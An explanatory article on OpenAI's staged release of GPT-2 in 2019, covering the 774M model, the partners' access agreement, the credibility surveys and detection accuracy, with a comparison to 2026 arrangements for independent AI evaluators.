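# OpenAI's August 2019 GPT-2 follow-up: the 774M release and the research partnerships

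## GPT-2 and its release in stages, February to July 2019

On 20 August 2019 OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, published the second-largest version of its language model GPT-2, with 774 million parameters. When it announced the model six months earlier, it released only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive text in bulk. Alongside the 774-million-parameter model, OpenAI published a report on the social effects of language models and a template contract for sharing unreleased models with outside researchers.

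### What GPT-2 is

A language model assigns probabilities to text. GPT-2 works through a text one piece at a time: given everything so far, it produces a probability for each of 50,257 possible next pieces, most of them words or parts of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text x as the product of these steps:

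p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is one piece of the text, and the vertical bar means "given". To generate text, a program picks the next piece according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A user who types an opening paragraph gets a continuation on the same subject in roughly the same style.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about eight million web pages. Checking that many pages by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three points from other users. They did not train the model separately to translate or summarise. But the web contains English sentences beside their French versions, and a model learns some translation by learning to predict such passages. Radford and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 beat the previous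 best results on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction, without training on the tests' own material. It remained far behind specialised systems on translation and summarising.

The model's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and the file that holds them is called the weights. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study of how AI researchers share their work, describes a trained model as code together with these numerical values, which other people can download, copy and edit. A developer therefore cannot take back weights it has released. OpenAI could delete the file from its own servers, but not the copies on other people's machines. A developer that keeps the weights and lets customers reach the model only through an online interface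 can still forbid particular uses, as Lawfare points out in comparing later models of the two kinds.

Whoever holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This often takes far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. In February, OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it would write reviews for a given star rating and product category.

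The same weights produce quite different text depending on how the program picks each next word, and the later results on detection and credibility depend on these sampling settings. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report OpenAI published in August, explains three of them. Temperature controls randomness. At 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero the text becomes fixed and repetitive. Top-k sampling restricts the choice to the k most likely words, for instance 40. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps only the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability, for instance half, so the number of candidates shrinks when a few words hold most of the probability and grows when it is spread over many. Researchers outside OpenAI developed nucleus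 sampling after the February announcement. Better sampling methods can thus appear after a model's weights are public, and the developer's estimate of what the model can do may be out of date within months.

GPT-2 came in four sizes. OpenAI acknowledged in the August notes to its published code that the parameter counts in the original paper were wrong. Older texts therefore call the two smallest models 117M and 345M. The table gives both counts, the month each model became public, and two of the scores Radford and colleagues reported. OpenAI released the largest model in November 2019, completing the staged release.

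| Corrected size | Size in the original paper | Public release | LAMBADA accuracy | Children's Book Test, common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | February 2019 | 45.99% | 87.65% |
| 355M | 345M | May 2019 | 55.48% | 92.35% |
| 774M | 762M | August 2019 | 60.12% | 93.45% |
| 1.5B | 1,542M | November 2019 | 63.24% | 93.30% |

LAMBADA is a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, and the passages are ones where people need at least 50 words or word-pieces of context to get it right. In the Children's Book Test the model chooses a missing word from ten candidates. On both, most of the gain came early. The 774M model already had more than four-fifths of the LAMBADA improvement between the smallest and the largest, and on common nouns it scored a shade above the largest. (The LAMBADA figure for the largest model also owes a good deal to a filter that ruled out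 unlikely final words; without it the score was 52.66%.)

OpenAI worried about how easily a user could get a usable page of prose, which tests of guessing a missing word measure only loosely. In February it wrote that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half of the attempts were reasonable on subjects well represented in the training text, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical subjects. With a larger model, users would discard fewer drafts, which could matter more to someone producing text in quantity than a few points on a test.

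### The February decision and the dispute over it

*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, listed possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing messages. People already did all of these things, but OpenAI argued that a machine that writes passable text would make each of them cheaper and let a small group work on a large scale.

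OpenAI published the smallest model, the code for sampling from it and the technical paper. It withheld the three larger sets of weights, the training text and the training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI accepted that some other groups could reproduce the work, and argued only that withholding the weights would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to return to the subject in six months, which is why the follow-up came in August.

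OpenAI first called this approach "staged release" in a May update to the announcement, which defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. Larger models tend to produce better output, so the developer releases the smallest first, watches how people use it, and uses the findings to decide about the next. In August, Solaiman and colleagues described the February release as the first stage of this process. But the February announcement gave no schedule and no commitment to release a larger model, so readers at the time had reason to think the larger models would be withheld indefinitely.

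Many researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. AI researchers ordinarily publish their software with their papers so that others can check the results and build on them, and Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described OpenAI as the first major research group known to have kept AI work secret on grounds of safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, feared that other private laboratories would take the decision as permission to publish less. It pointed to BERT, a language model that Google had released in full a few months earlier and that had already led to much further research. OpenAI had also let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, while researchers had no access. EFF complained that OpenAI had offered a bullet-point list of dangers without a rigorous assessment, so outsiders could not judge how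 serious the dangers were or work on remedies.

EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer, waits for a repair and then publishes. Text generation has no manufacturer who can issue a repair, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The criticism of the analogy seems right, but it is a weaker objection to the policy itself, because time can be useful for building detectors or warning the public even where no complete repair exists. That defence works only if outsiders have something to study in the meantime, and in February they had little besides the smallest model.

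Others thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. In an open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang argued at length that the danger was overstated. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. Restricting access may be the only protection against destructive technologies, Zhang argued, but deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Zhang gave the example of Photoshop, noting that photo editing served Stalin well when few people suspected it but did little harm once everyone did. Zhang added that GPT-2's text was too incoherent for direct misuse, citing OpenAI's own showcase story, in which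 unicorns named for a single horn have four.

The evidence for that last point was weaker than it looked. Zhang had drawn on a page of unselected GPT-2 samples, but Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that it was the wrong page, and Zhang added a correction. The real raw samples were much closer in quality to the showcase stories. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, Stanford student Eric Zelikman replied to the Photoshop comparison by arguing that distrust of photographs harms society less than distrust of writing would, because photographs mostly support what people tell one another in words. Misuse also did not require long, coherent articles, since someone could flood a discussion with short, varied comments to fake popular support. An earlier campaign of fake comments to the US communications regulator was detected because the comments followed nearly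 the same format, and a language model would remove that clue.

Critics and defenders of OpenAI's policy agreed more about how easily GPT-2 could be replicated than their tone suggested. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, told a panel that the policy would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious groups, who could work from the published paper. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that training an equivalent model in a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Zelikman, defending OpenAI, expected a copy online within a few months and conceded that governments and large companies, which had most to gain from the model, could already build their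 own. The two sides disagreed about whether a few months' delay justified keeping the research closed.

OpenAI's policy staff had explained their thinking on the day of the announcement in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Miles Brundage noted that researchers had withheld models before, but said OpenAI differed by publicly giving misuse as its reason, hoping to make such decisions an explicit norm among laboratories. Jack Clark compared the announcement to a manufacturer telling the press that its new lawn mower leaks a little oil. Clark said reporters felt that AI's faults got too little coverage, and that a better discussion might follow if OpenAI raised them itself. Amanda Askell stressed honesty about what the laboratory was holding back and why. Askell and Brundage added in the panel discussion with Anandkumar that they were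 not confident that good uses of the full model would outweigh bad ones.

These replies answer the charge of secrecy better than the charge of hype. OpenAI was open about withholding the model, and the argument that followed was the kind Brundage wanted. Clark's hope for the press fared worse, at least at first; EFF quoted the headline "Brace for the robot apocalypse." Even a candid explanation did not let anyone check the model. EFF and Zelikman, from opposite sides, both proposed that OpenAI give researchers access to it, Zelikman under contract and for defined purposes. Zhang suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it really thought the model dangerous.

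### The May release

In May 2019 OpenAI published the 355M model and began giving selected partners access to the two larger ones. OpenAI judged the 355M model's risk of misuse to be higher than the smallest model's but substantially lower than the largest's. It also thought many groups could already train a similarly capable model. That was plausible on size alone, since the 355M model was about as large as the biggest version of BERT, although BERT was not built to write continuous text.

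OpenAI listed the other considerations: how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much human selection the process involved, what misuse it had seen or experts could infer, how much demand there was for good uses, and when others were likely to publish. It gave no weights or thresholds and said it was still uncertain about some of these. An outsider could not have worked out from the list why 355 million parameters was acceptable in May and 774 million was not.

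OpenAI released a large collection of synthetic text with the model. For each of the four model sizes, it included 250,000 samples drawn at temperature 1 with no restriction on word choice and another 250,000 drawn with top-k set to 40. For comparison, it added 250,000 human-written documents from the same source as the training text. It also released samples from the full-size model fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, so that researchers could test whether fine-tuning hides a text's origin.

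This partly answered the complaint that nobody could check OpenAI's claims. Anyone could now read thousands of unselected samples from the 1.5B model and compare them with the stories in the February announcement. But they still could not prompt that model themselves or fine-tune it for a purpose OpenAI had not thought of, and those uses mattered most for judging the danger.

The third part of the release was a detector, a program that classifies a text as human or synthetic. OpenAI kept it simple, as a baseline for others to improve on. It counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, gives more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to classify the text from the weighted counts. It does not represent the meaning of sentences. It did well on text sampled with top-k set to 40 and less well on text sampled without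 that restriction, where its accuracy fell as the models grew.

OpenAI spent part of the summer on the question of who should make such decisions, which its critics had raised in February. In March it had co-hosted a discussion of publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organisations concerned with AI. In June, according to Solaiman and colleagues, the two began a joint project to draw up questions researchers might ask before publishing work with potentially large effects. The project had published nothing by August, when OpenAI had to decide whether to release the 774M model.

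## Four university partners and the agreement they signed

While that project was under way, outside researchers were studying the models OpenAI had withheld. Solaiman and colleagues name four partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. In its follow-up post of 20 August, OpenAI wrote that the four were analysing both the 774M model and the unreleased 1.5B model. It planned to publish the larger one within a few months, but said a partner's finding could change the plan. Hardly anyone else could run a model of that size, apart from the handful of groups that had trained something similar. The public therefore depended heavily on what the partners could examine and what their contracts let them publish.

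### What the partners set out to study

At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain studied how readily people believe disinformation written by a language model. They had run their first surveys by August, and OpenAI used the results in its decision about the 774M model.

Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) explored how terrorists and extremists could misuse GPT-2 online. Solaiman and colleagues judged that well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones, were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model and the hardest to observe. They wrote that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups but could help through its work with Middlebury and Cornell.

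The Oregon researchers were developing bias probes, inputs designed to show a model's tendency to produce certain kinds of output. OpenAI had tried a rough version itself, giving GPT-2 an opening such as "Police describe the suspect as", collecting at least 100 continuations and tallying the descriptions of the person. A single opening reveals little about a model that can write on almost any subject, so OpenAI wanted a battery of probes, ranging from racial and gender bias to apparent belief in conspiracy theories. It hoped to use them to document the 1.5B model if it released that model.

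The Austin researchers wanted to know how well a detector can recognise GPT-2's text after someone has fine-tuned the model on a specialised subject, and whether a detector built for one language model also works on text from another. A website trying to catch fake reviews faces both problems, because it does not know which model the sender used or what texts the sender fine-tuned it on.

These were sensible subjects, but none of the four projects, as OpenAI described them, set out to measure how much labour GPT-2 would save a spammer or a propagandist, even though OpenAI's February warning was mainly about the cost of misuse.

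### A copy of the model or a window onto it

OpenAI offered partners a copy of the model for research use under a non-commercial legal agreement, access to a secure interface for sampling from the larger models, or both.

Researchers with a copy of the model can fine-tune it, inspect the probability it gives each word and run it as often as their computers allow. Researchers with only a sampling interface send in a prompt and get text back, while the developer keeps the weights and can end access at any time. Solaiman and colleagues do not record which kind of access each partner had, but the projects had different needs. Cornell needed only finished articles to show readers, and Oregon could have sent its probes through an interface. Austin would have needed the weights to fine-tune the 1.5B model, unless OpenAI did it for them.

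Someone can steal or leak a copy held on a university's server, and OpenAI could not recall it any more than it could recall a public release. With those partners, OpenAI relied mostly on the contract for protection.

### The terms, clause by clause

The contract was called the Software Access Agreement. OpenAI published a generic version for other organisations to reuse, and VentureBeat reported that the follow-up post linked to it. The August report only summarises the key terms and omits the contract's definitions, including any definition of the "safety grounds" on which OpenAI could block a publication.

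The agreement licensed the partner to use the model free of charge for internal research on natural language processing. The licence was not exclusive, and the partner could not transfer or sublicense it.

Under that licence, the partner could use the model only for the "Approved Uses" set out in an exhibit, which differed for each partner. It could not pass the model to third parties or use it commercially, and it needed permission to publish derivative works. The exhibit's terms were especially important for work such as a terrorism centre's study of extremist misuse, which is not obviously research on natural language processing.

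The partner had to update OpenAI on its research every four weeks. It also had to give feedback on the model's properties and, at the end of the evaluation period, submit a written report on its work and any key scientific discoveries.

*Publication.* The partner had to send OpenAI the manuscript for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. It could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. It also had to credit OpenAI in the customary way.

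In the agreement, OpenAI guaranteed only that it held the rights to the model, and the partner gave no guarantee about its feedback. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability "significantly" but did not limit the partner's, so a university whose copy leaked could have faced a claim of any size.

*Termination.* The agreement ended automatically with the evaluation period. It could end sooner if one side seriously breached it and did not fix the breach within 30 days of written notice. Either side could also leave on 30 days' written notice, and the summary includes no requirement to give a reason.

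### An unwelcome paper

Suppose that in September 2019 the Austin researchers find that text from the 1.5B model, fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, evades every detector they try. They write a paper arguing that OpenAI should not release the model. OpenAI plans to release it within weeks.

The experiment falls within Austin's project, so the approved uses probably cover it. They might not have if the Oregon group had found the same result while looking for bias. OpenAI learns of the finding early, in the next four-weekly update. No clause in the summary lets OpenAI order the researchers to drop the subject, but it can end the agreement with a month's notice, perhaps before they have finished their experiments. This is arguably OpenAI's strongest power, because the requirement to act only on safety grounds applies to approving publications and not to ending the agreement.

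If the work gets that far, the researchers send OpenAI their manuscript. OpenAI cannot refuse it for being embarrassing, for criticising the release plan or for reaching a conclusion OpenAI thinks is wrong. It can refuse if it considers publication unsafe, which is easy to argue about a paper on defeating detectors, since a spammer could follow the method. The researchers could cut the method and resubmit with only the result. If OpenAI still objected, they would have nobody to appeal to under the terms in the summary. The summary also sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer, and because the partner needs written approval, OpenAI could hold up the paper by not replying.

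Even with approval, the researchers might be unable to share the evidence readers would need to check their finding. Their fine-tuned model is presumably a derivative work, and the summary does not limit OpenAI to safety reasons for refusing to let them publish it.

OpenAI could not stop people who had not signed the agreement. From 20 August, they could fine-tune the 774M model on restaurant reviews, test the same detectors and publish the result. OpenAI would also have learned of the finding despite the agreement, because it had said that its partners' research would count in its release decisions. So the people deciding about the 1.5B model would have known of the danger even if the public did not. How reassuring that is depends on how much one trusts OpenAI to act against its own plan.

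### How independent the partners were

In the weeks after the February announcement, EFF and Eric Zelikman had asked OpenAI to let researchers use the full model, and the partnerships gave a few researchers that access. People outside the company could now test claims that critics had only been able to argue about. OpenAI also made a concession by limiting what it could suppress to safety grounds, since an ordinary confidentiality clause would have let it suppress much more.

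Some evidence suggests that OpenAI tolerated inconvenient results. Its August report accompanied the release of a larger model but included two findings that were reasons for caution about that release. Cornell found that many readers believed GPT-2's articles, and CTEC found that fine-tuning on narrower collections of text tends to make the output seem more human.

But OpenAI chose the partners, agreed what each could do with the model and judged which of their papers were safe to publish. Some negotiations seem to have failed, because Solaiman and colleagues thank all the prospective partners, whether or not they worked together. They do not explain why, so it is unclear whether OpenAI turned institutions away or the institutions refused terms such as unlimited liability. A partner that hoped to study OpenAI's next model also had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

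The Cornell work shows how close the two sides could become. Kreps and McCain later published a journal article with Miles Brundage of OpenAI as a co-author. The article declares that Kreps and McCain had access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement. Academics often write papers with the people who supply their materials, and the declaration lets readers take the connection into account. The connection does not show that OpenAI shaped the results. But Brundage also co-wrote the August report, which defended OpenAI's release policy, so the article cannot serve as an independent check on that policy.

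### What OpenAI thought was wrong with the arrangement

OpenAI recommended that the field build "infrastructure for distributed risk analysis", meaning ways for many groups to examine a model's dangers before its developer publishes it. Solaiman and colleagues described three weaknesses in their own attempt.

The agreements took a long time to make because each needed detailed negotiation. OpenAI suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics consortia do with their data. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had given researchers early access to a similar text generator called GROVER, had also noted that such access was hard to extend to many people.

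Security was another difficulty, since each additional partner made a hack or a leak more likely. The third concern was fairness, because many researchers already couldn't afford to train a model like GPT-2, and private sharing could leave those with little computing power further behind the selected partners. Adding partners would make sharing fairer but less secure, and faster vetting would not resolve that conflict. Wider use of sampling interfaces might ease it, but would rule out experiments that need the weights.

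OpenAI's list leaves out the conflict of interest that the imagined paper would raise. Solaiman and colleagues mention such conflicts only in commercial settings, but a developer that decides whether research on its own model is safe to publish has one even when no money is involved.

They also concluded from the negotiations that there was "no standardizable model sharing approach". That is in tension with the follow-up post, which presented the template as a way to make such partnerships easier and called staged release combined with model sharing a likely "key foundation of responsible publication in AI". The two positions are compatible if the template is only a starting draft. Another laboratory could copy the licence and the termination clause and save some legal work, but it would still have to negotiate the approved uses with each partner.

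### Publication rights in 2026

By late 2026 developers had given outsiders much more say over publishing their own findings. In October Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began giving what it calls employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic commits to letting METR publish its risk assessments and sets conditions for evaluators' independence, including that they hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto the reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

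METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, tell readers that Anthropic had used this right, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the terms in the summary, a partner in 2019 had no comparable right to disclose, so if OpenAI had refused to allow a paper's publication, the public might never have learned that the paper existed.

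OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four "embedded assessors", outside organisations whose staff work within the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* states that they publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's September principles for assessors already included time to fix problems before publication.

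Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to compare the pilot directly with the 2019 partnerships. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception.

| | Software Access Agreement, 2019 | Transluce pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | Partner needs OpenAI's written approval | Transluce has editorial control |
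| Grounds for intervention | Safety only, but OpenAI can block the whole paper | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results on unreleased models | Partner can publish with approval | Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Telling readers about restrictions | No such right in the summary | Transluce can disclose refused requests for access, and redactions that affected its conclusions |
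| Disagreements | No procedure in the summary | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The other assessors' terms are broadly similar. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

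There is also now a common standard, which OpenAI thought was out of reach in 2019. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find.

OpenAI still controls access. It approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides on each request to see more and receives the report before the public does. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mowshowitz agreed, but welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access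 to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, the first author of the August 2019 report and now policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed the need for expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

The developers' rights have grown in one respect. The 2019 agreement let OpenAI withhold approval only for safety reasons, whereas both companies can now seek to remove information simply because it is not public. This is partly because outsiders now see more. A university with a copy of GPT-2 learned about one model, while evaluators working inside a company come across its training methods, internal tests and unreleased systems, which competitors would like to know about.

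Today, METR's terms at Anthropic would allow the imagined Austin paper to include its main conclusion, but possibly not the evidence behind it. Transluce's terms at OpenAI would prevent the paper from being published if it studied a model that existed only inside the company, although the board committee would receive the full findings.

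## 20 August 2019: the case for releasing the 774M model

On 20 August OpenAI released the 774M weights, new documentation of GPT-2's biases, the report by Solaiman and colleagues and the template agreement for partners. In its follow-up post, OpenAI wrote that it had found over the previous six months that coordinating publication between laboratories was difficult but possible, that people found synthetic text convincing, and that detecting such text was "a genuinely difficult research problem". It added that the research on how convincing people find synthetic text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

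Solaiman and colleagues briefly explained why OpenAI released the 774M model. They had found minimal evidence of misuse, people were putting the smaller models to good use, and the partnerships and discussions about publication norms had added to OpenAI's confidence.

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI's researchers watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They also consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials, and built proofs of concept. They sorted those who might misuse the model into three tiers by skill and resources.

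The lowest tier consisted of people with few skills, acting from ideology or curiosity. Solaiman and colleagues cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users' messages until trolls taught it to post offensive remarks. GPT-2's weights do not change as people use it, so users could not corrupt it in the same way, but they could still give it malicious prompts. The middle tier consisted of programmers able to build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of the state-sponsored and other well-funded groups that the security industry calls "advanced persistent threats".

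People on the forums discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no direct misuse there, no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans. The discussion had died down by the May release, and those who took part seemed to understand little about machine learning. OpenAI attributed their interest to the press coverage in February. Programmers in the middle tier had already published tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. Solaiman and colleagues rated these tools' potential for malicious use as high, because many malicious groups organise on those services. They saw little immediate risk, however, because fitting such a tool into a working operation takes time.

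OpenAI did not reveal how it did the monitoring, explaining that drawing attention to a source makes it less reliable in future, a concern familiar to researchers of extremism. That is a fair reason for not naming forums, but a weaker one for omitting how many OpenAI watched and how often. Without those details, an outsider cannot judge how thorough the search was.

Forum monitoring could reveal almost nothing about the top tier, because state agencies do not plan their campaigns on public message boards. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not name the governments or describe the experiments. This gap matters less to the release decision because a government could train its own model, and Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the lower two tiers.

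The middle tier is the bigger problem for OpenAI's argument because a commercial spammer has no reason to announce a new method on a forum. To catch one, OpenAI would have had to find GPT-2's text among the reviews, comments and web pages where spammers post it, which would require a reliable detector.

### What the Cornell surveys measured

OpenAI published two sets of figures from Cornell on the same day that look inconsistent. In the follow-up post, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's text credible, compared with 83% for a real New York Times article. In the August report, the figures are about 66% for the 355M model and about 75% for both the 774M and 1.5B models.

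The 72% comes from the first survey, which Kreps and McCain described in a Foreign Affairs article that Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They gave GPT-2 the opening of a Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean ship, generated 20 continuations and kept the three that seemed most convincing. About 500 people then read the real opening, followed by either one of the three continuations or the rest of the real article. The best continuation scored 72% and the worst 58%.

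Kreps and McCain wrote only that they used the publicly available GPT-2, but they opened their article with a passage from one of the three stories. The same passage appears in the supplement to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), among the texts from the 355M model. So the 66% in the August report is probably the average for the three stories, which would put the remaining story at about 68%.

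| Model | Date of survey | Respondents | Readers who found the text credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355M | 1 July 2019 | 501 | 58% to 72% by story, about 66% overall; real article 83% |
| 1.5B | 24 July 2019 | 504 | about 75% |
| 774M | 10 August 2019 | 507 | about 75% |

(The dates come from the supplement's table of respondents. Its text puts the 774M survey on 9 September, which cannot be right, because Solaiman and colleagues reported the result on 20 August.)

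The figure in the follow-up post was for the best of three stories from a model that had been public since May. The 75% figure for the 774M model was the one relevant to the August decision.

The 75% figure also depends on selection by the researchers, who kept only the three or four most readable of 20 outputs from each model. They discarded outputs with bad grammar, wrong facts about named people or sudden changes of subject, but did not apply these criteria very strictly. As an example of a factual error, the supplement cites a story in which the congressman Ted Lieu chairs a nonexistent "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", yet that story was one of the three in the first survey. Another of the three gave DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. More than half of the readers of each story still found it credible.

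Respondents may have been trusting the opening, which a Times reporter had written. Kreps and McCain thought a human-written opening was realistic, because a propagandist would write the false claim and use the model to fill out the article. But the surveys therefore tested whether GPT-2 could continue a credible article without making it less credible, which is easier than writing a credible one from scratch.

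The samples were also small for fine comparisons. The researchers recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned about 125 to each text in the first survey and 100 in the later ones. With 100 readers, chance can move a score of 75% by about eight points in either direction. One 774M story outscored both the real article and the 1.5B stories, perhaps partly by chance.

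Finding a story credible is also different from acting on it. In the first survey, about a quarter of readers of the real article said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion said this of the least credible synthetic story. The completed study, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, later found that reading synthetic stories did little to change policy views, but OpenAI did not have that result in August.

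OpenAI's evidence was awkward for its plan to release the 774M model and hold back the 1.5B model. If readers believed selected stories from both models equally often, the August release gave a propagandist willing to sort through drafts most of what the larger model could offer. The remaining reason for holding back the 1.5B model was reliability, since its users might have to discard fewer drafts. The summer surveys could not measure this because the researchers had removed the bad drafts before showing the stories to respondents. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the relationship between reliability and peak quality needed more research.

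### Why 95% accuracy was not enough

Software might recognise synthetic text when readers cannot. Solaiman and colleagues tested the word-counting detector that OpenAI had released in May. Half of the test texts were synthetic, so guessing would have scored 50%. On text sampled at temperature 1, the detector was right 88% of the time for the 124M model but only 74% for the 1.5B model. With top-k set to 40, it scored 97% for the 124M model and 93% for the 1.5B model. Restricting a model to its most likely words makes its text easier to detect, but a spammer can choose not to restrict it.

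They also tried a "zero-shot" method, which uses a language model as a detector without training it further. They used the 1.5B model to calculate the probability of a whole text, then classified the text by whether that probability passed a threshold. This method was 83% to 85% accurate on text generated with top-k sampling, which was worse than counting words. When they fine-tuned the generator on Amazon reviews but kept the original model as the detector, accuracy fell to 76%.

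Other groups had done better, with scores between 92% and 97% in various settings. In the follow-up post, OpenAI wrote that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. This sounds excessive until one considers how rare synthetic text may be. If a share p of all posts is synthetic, and the detector is right with probability a on both kinds of post, the share of its flags that are correct is

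pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are synthetic.

| Accuracy on both kinds of post | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

At 95%, the detector finds nearly all the synthetic posts but wrongly flags five human-written posts for every synthetic one it catches. The website can require stronger evidence before flagging a post, which protects human writers but lets more synthetic posts through. The accuracy figures in the August report combine the two kinds of error, so a website could not have used them to work out how many users it would wrongly accuse.

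Solaiman and colleagues therefore put much of their hope in metadata, such as how quickly someone writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Large platforms already used these signals against human spammers, which gave OpenAI "some reassurance" that better text generators alone would not make large-scale abuse possible. The argument is reasonable for a network of fake accounts on Facebook, but metadata is less helpful to a reader who comes across a fake news site or a teacher with a single essay. GLTR, a program that shows readers how predictable each word of a text is, raised untrained readers' accuracy at detecting generated text from 54% to 72%.

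### Would releasing the generator help the defenders?

In their work on GROVER, Zellers and colleagues drew a different lesson from the difficulty of detection, concluding that developers should release large generators so that defenders could use them. Solaiman and colleagues report that the largest GROVER model recognised text from the GROVER family with 92% accuracy, and that larger models made better detectors. A model trained to write in a certain way has learned the patterns that distinguish such writing.

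OpenAI agreed that this would help but replied that a release also enables misuse and that the defences are not impenetrable. Its own test with Amazon reviews supports the reply. An attacker can fine-tune a copy of the released model and keep the result private, leaving defenders with only the original. Researchers at Facebook had found a related weakness in detectors, which transferred well between models of similar size trained on similar data, but much less well to models trained on different data.

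Seven years later, the best detectors rarely flag human writing as machine-written on the kinds of text researchers have tested. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the commercial detector Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period with little or no AI-generated text. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 100 human posts in the million above. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), a newer version had a false-positive rate of 0.00% and caught 96.7% of wholly AI-written documents. But *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that some strong detectors confidently label human writing as machine-written when its subject is outside their training.

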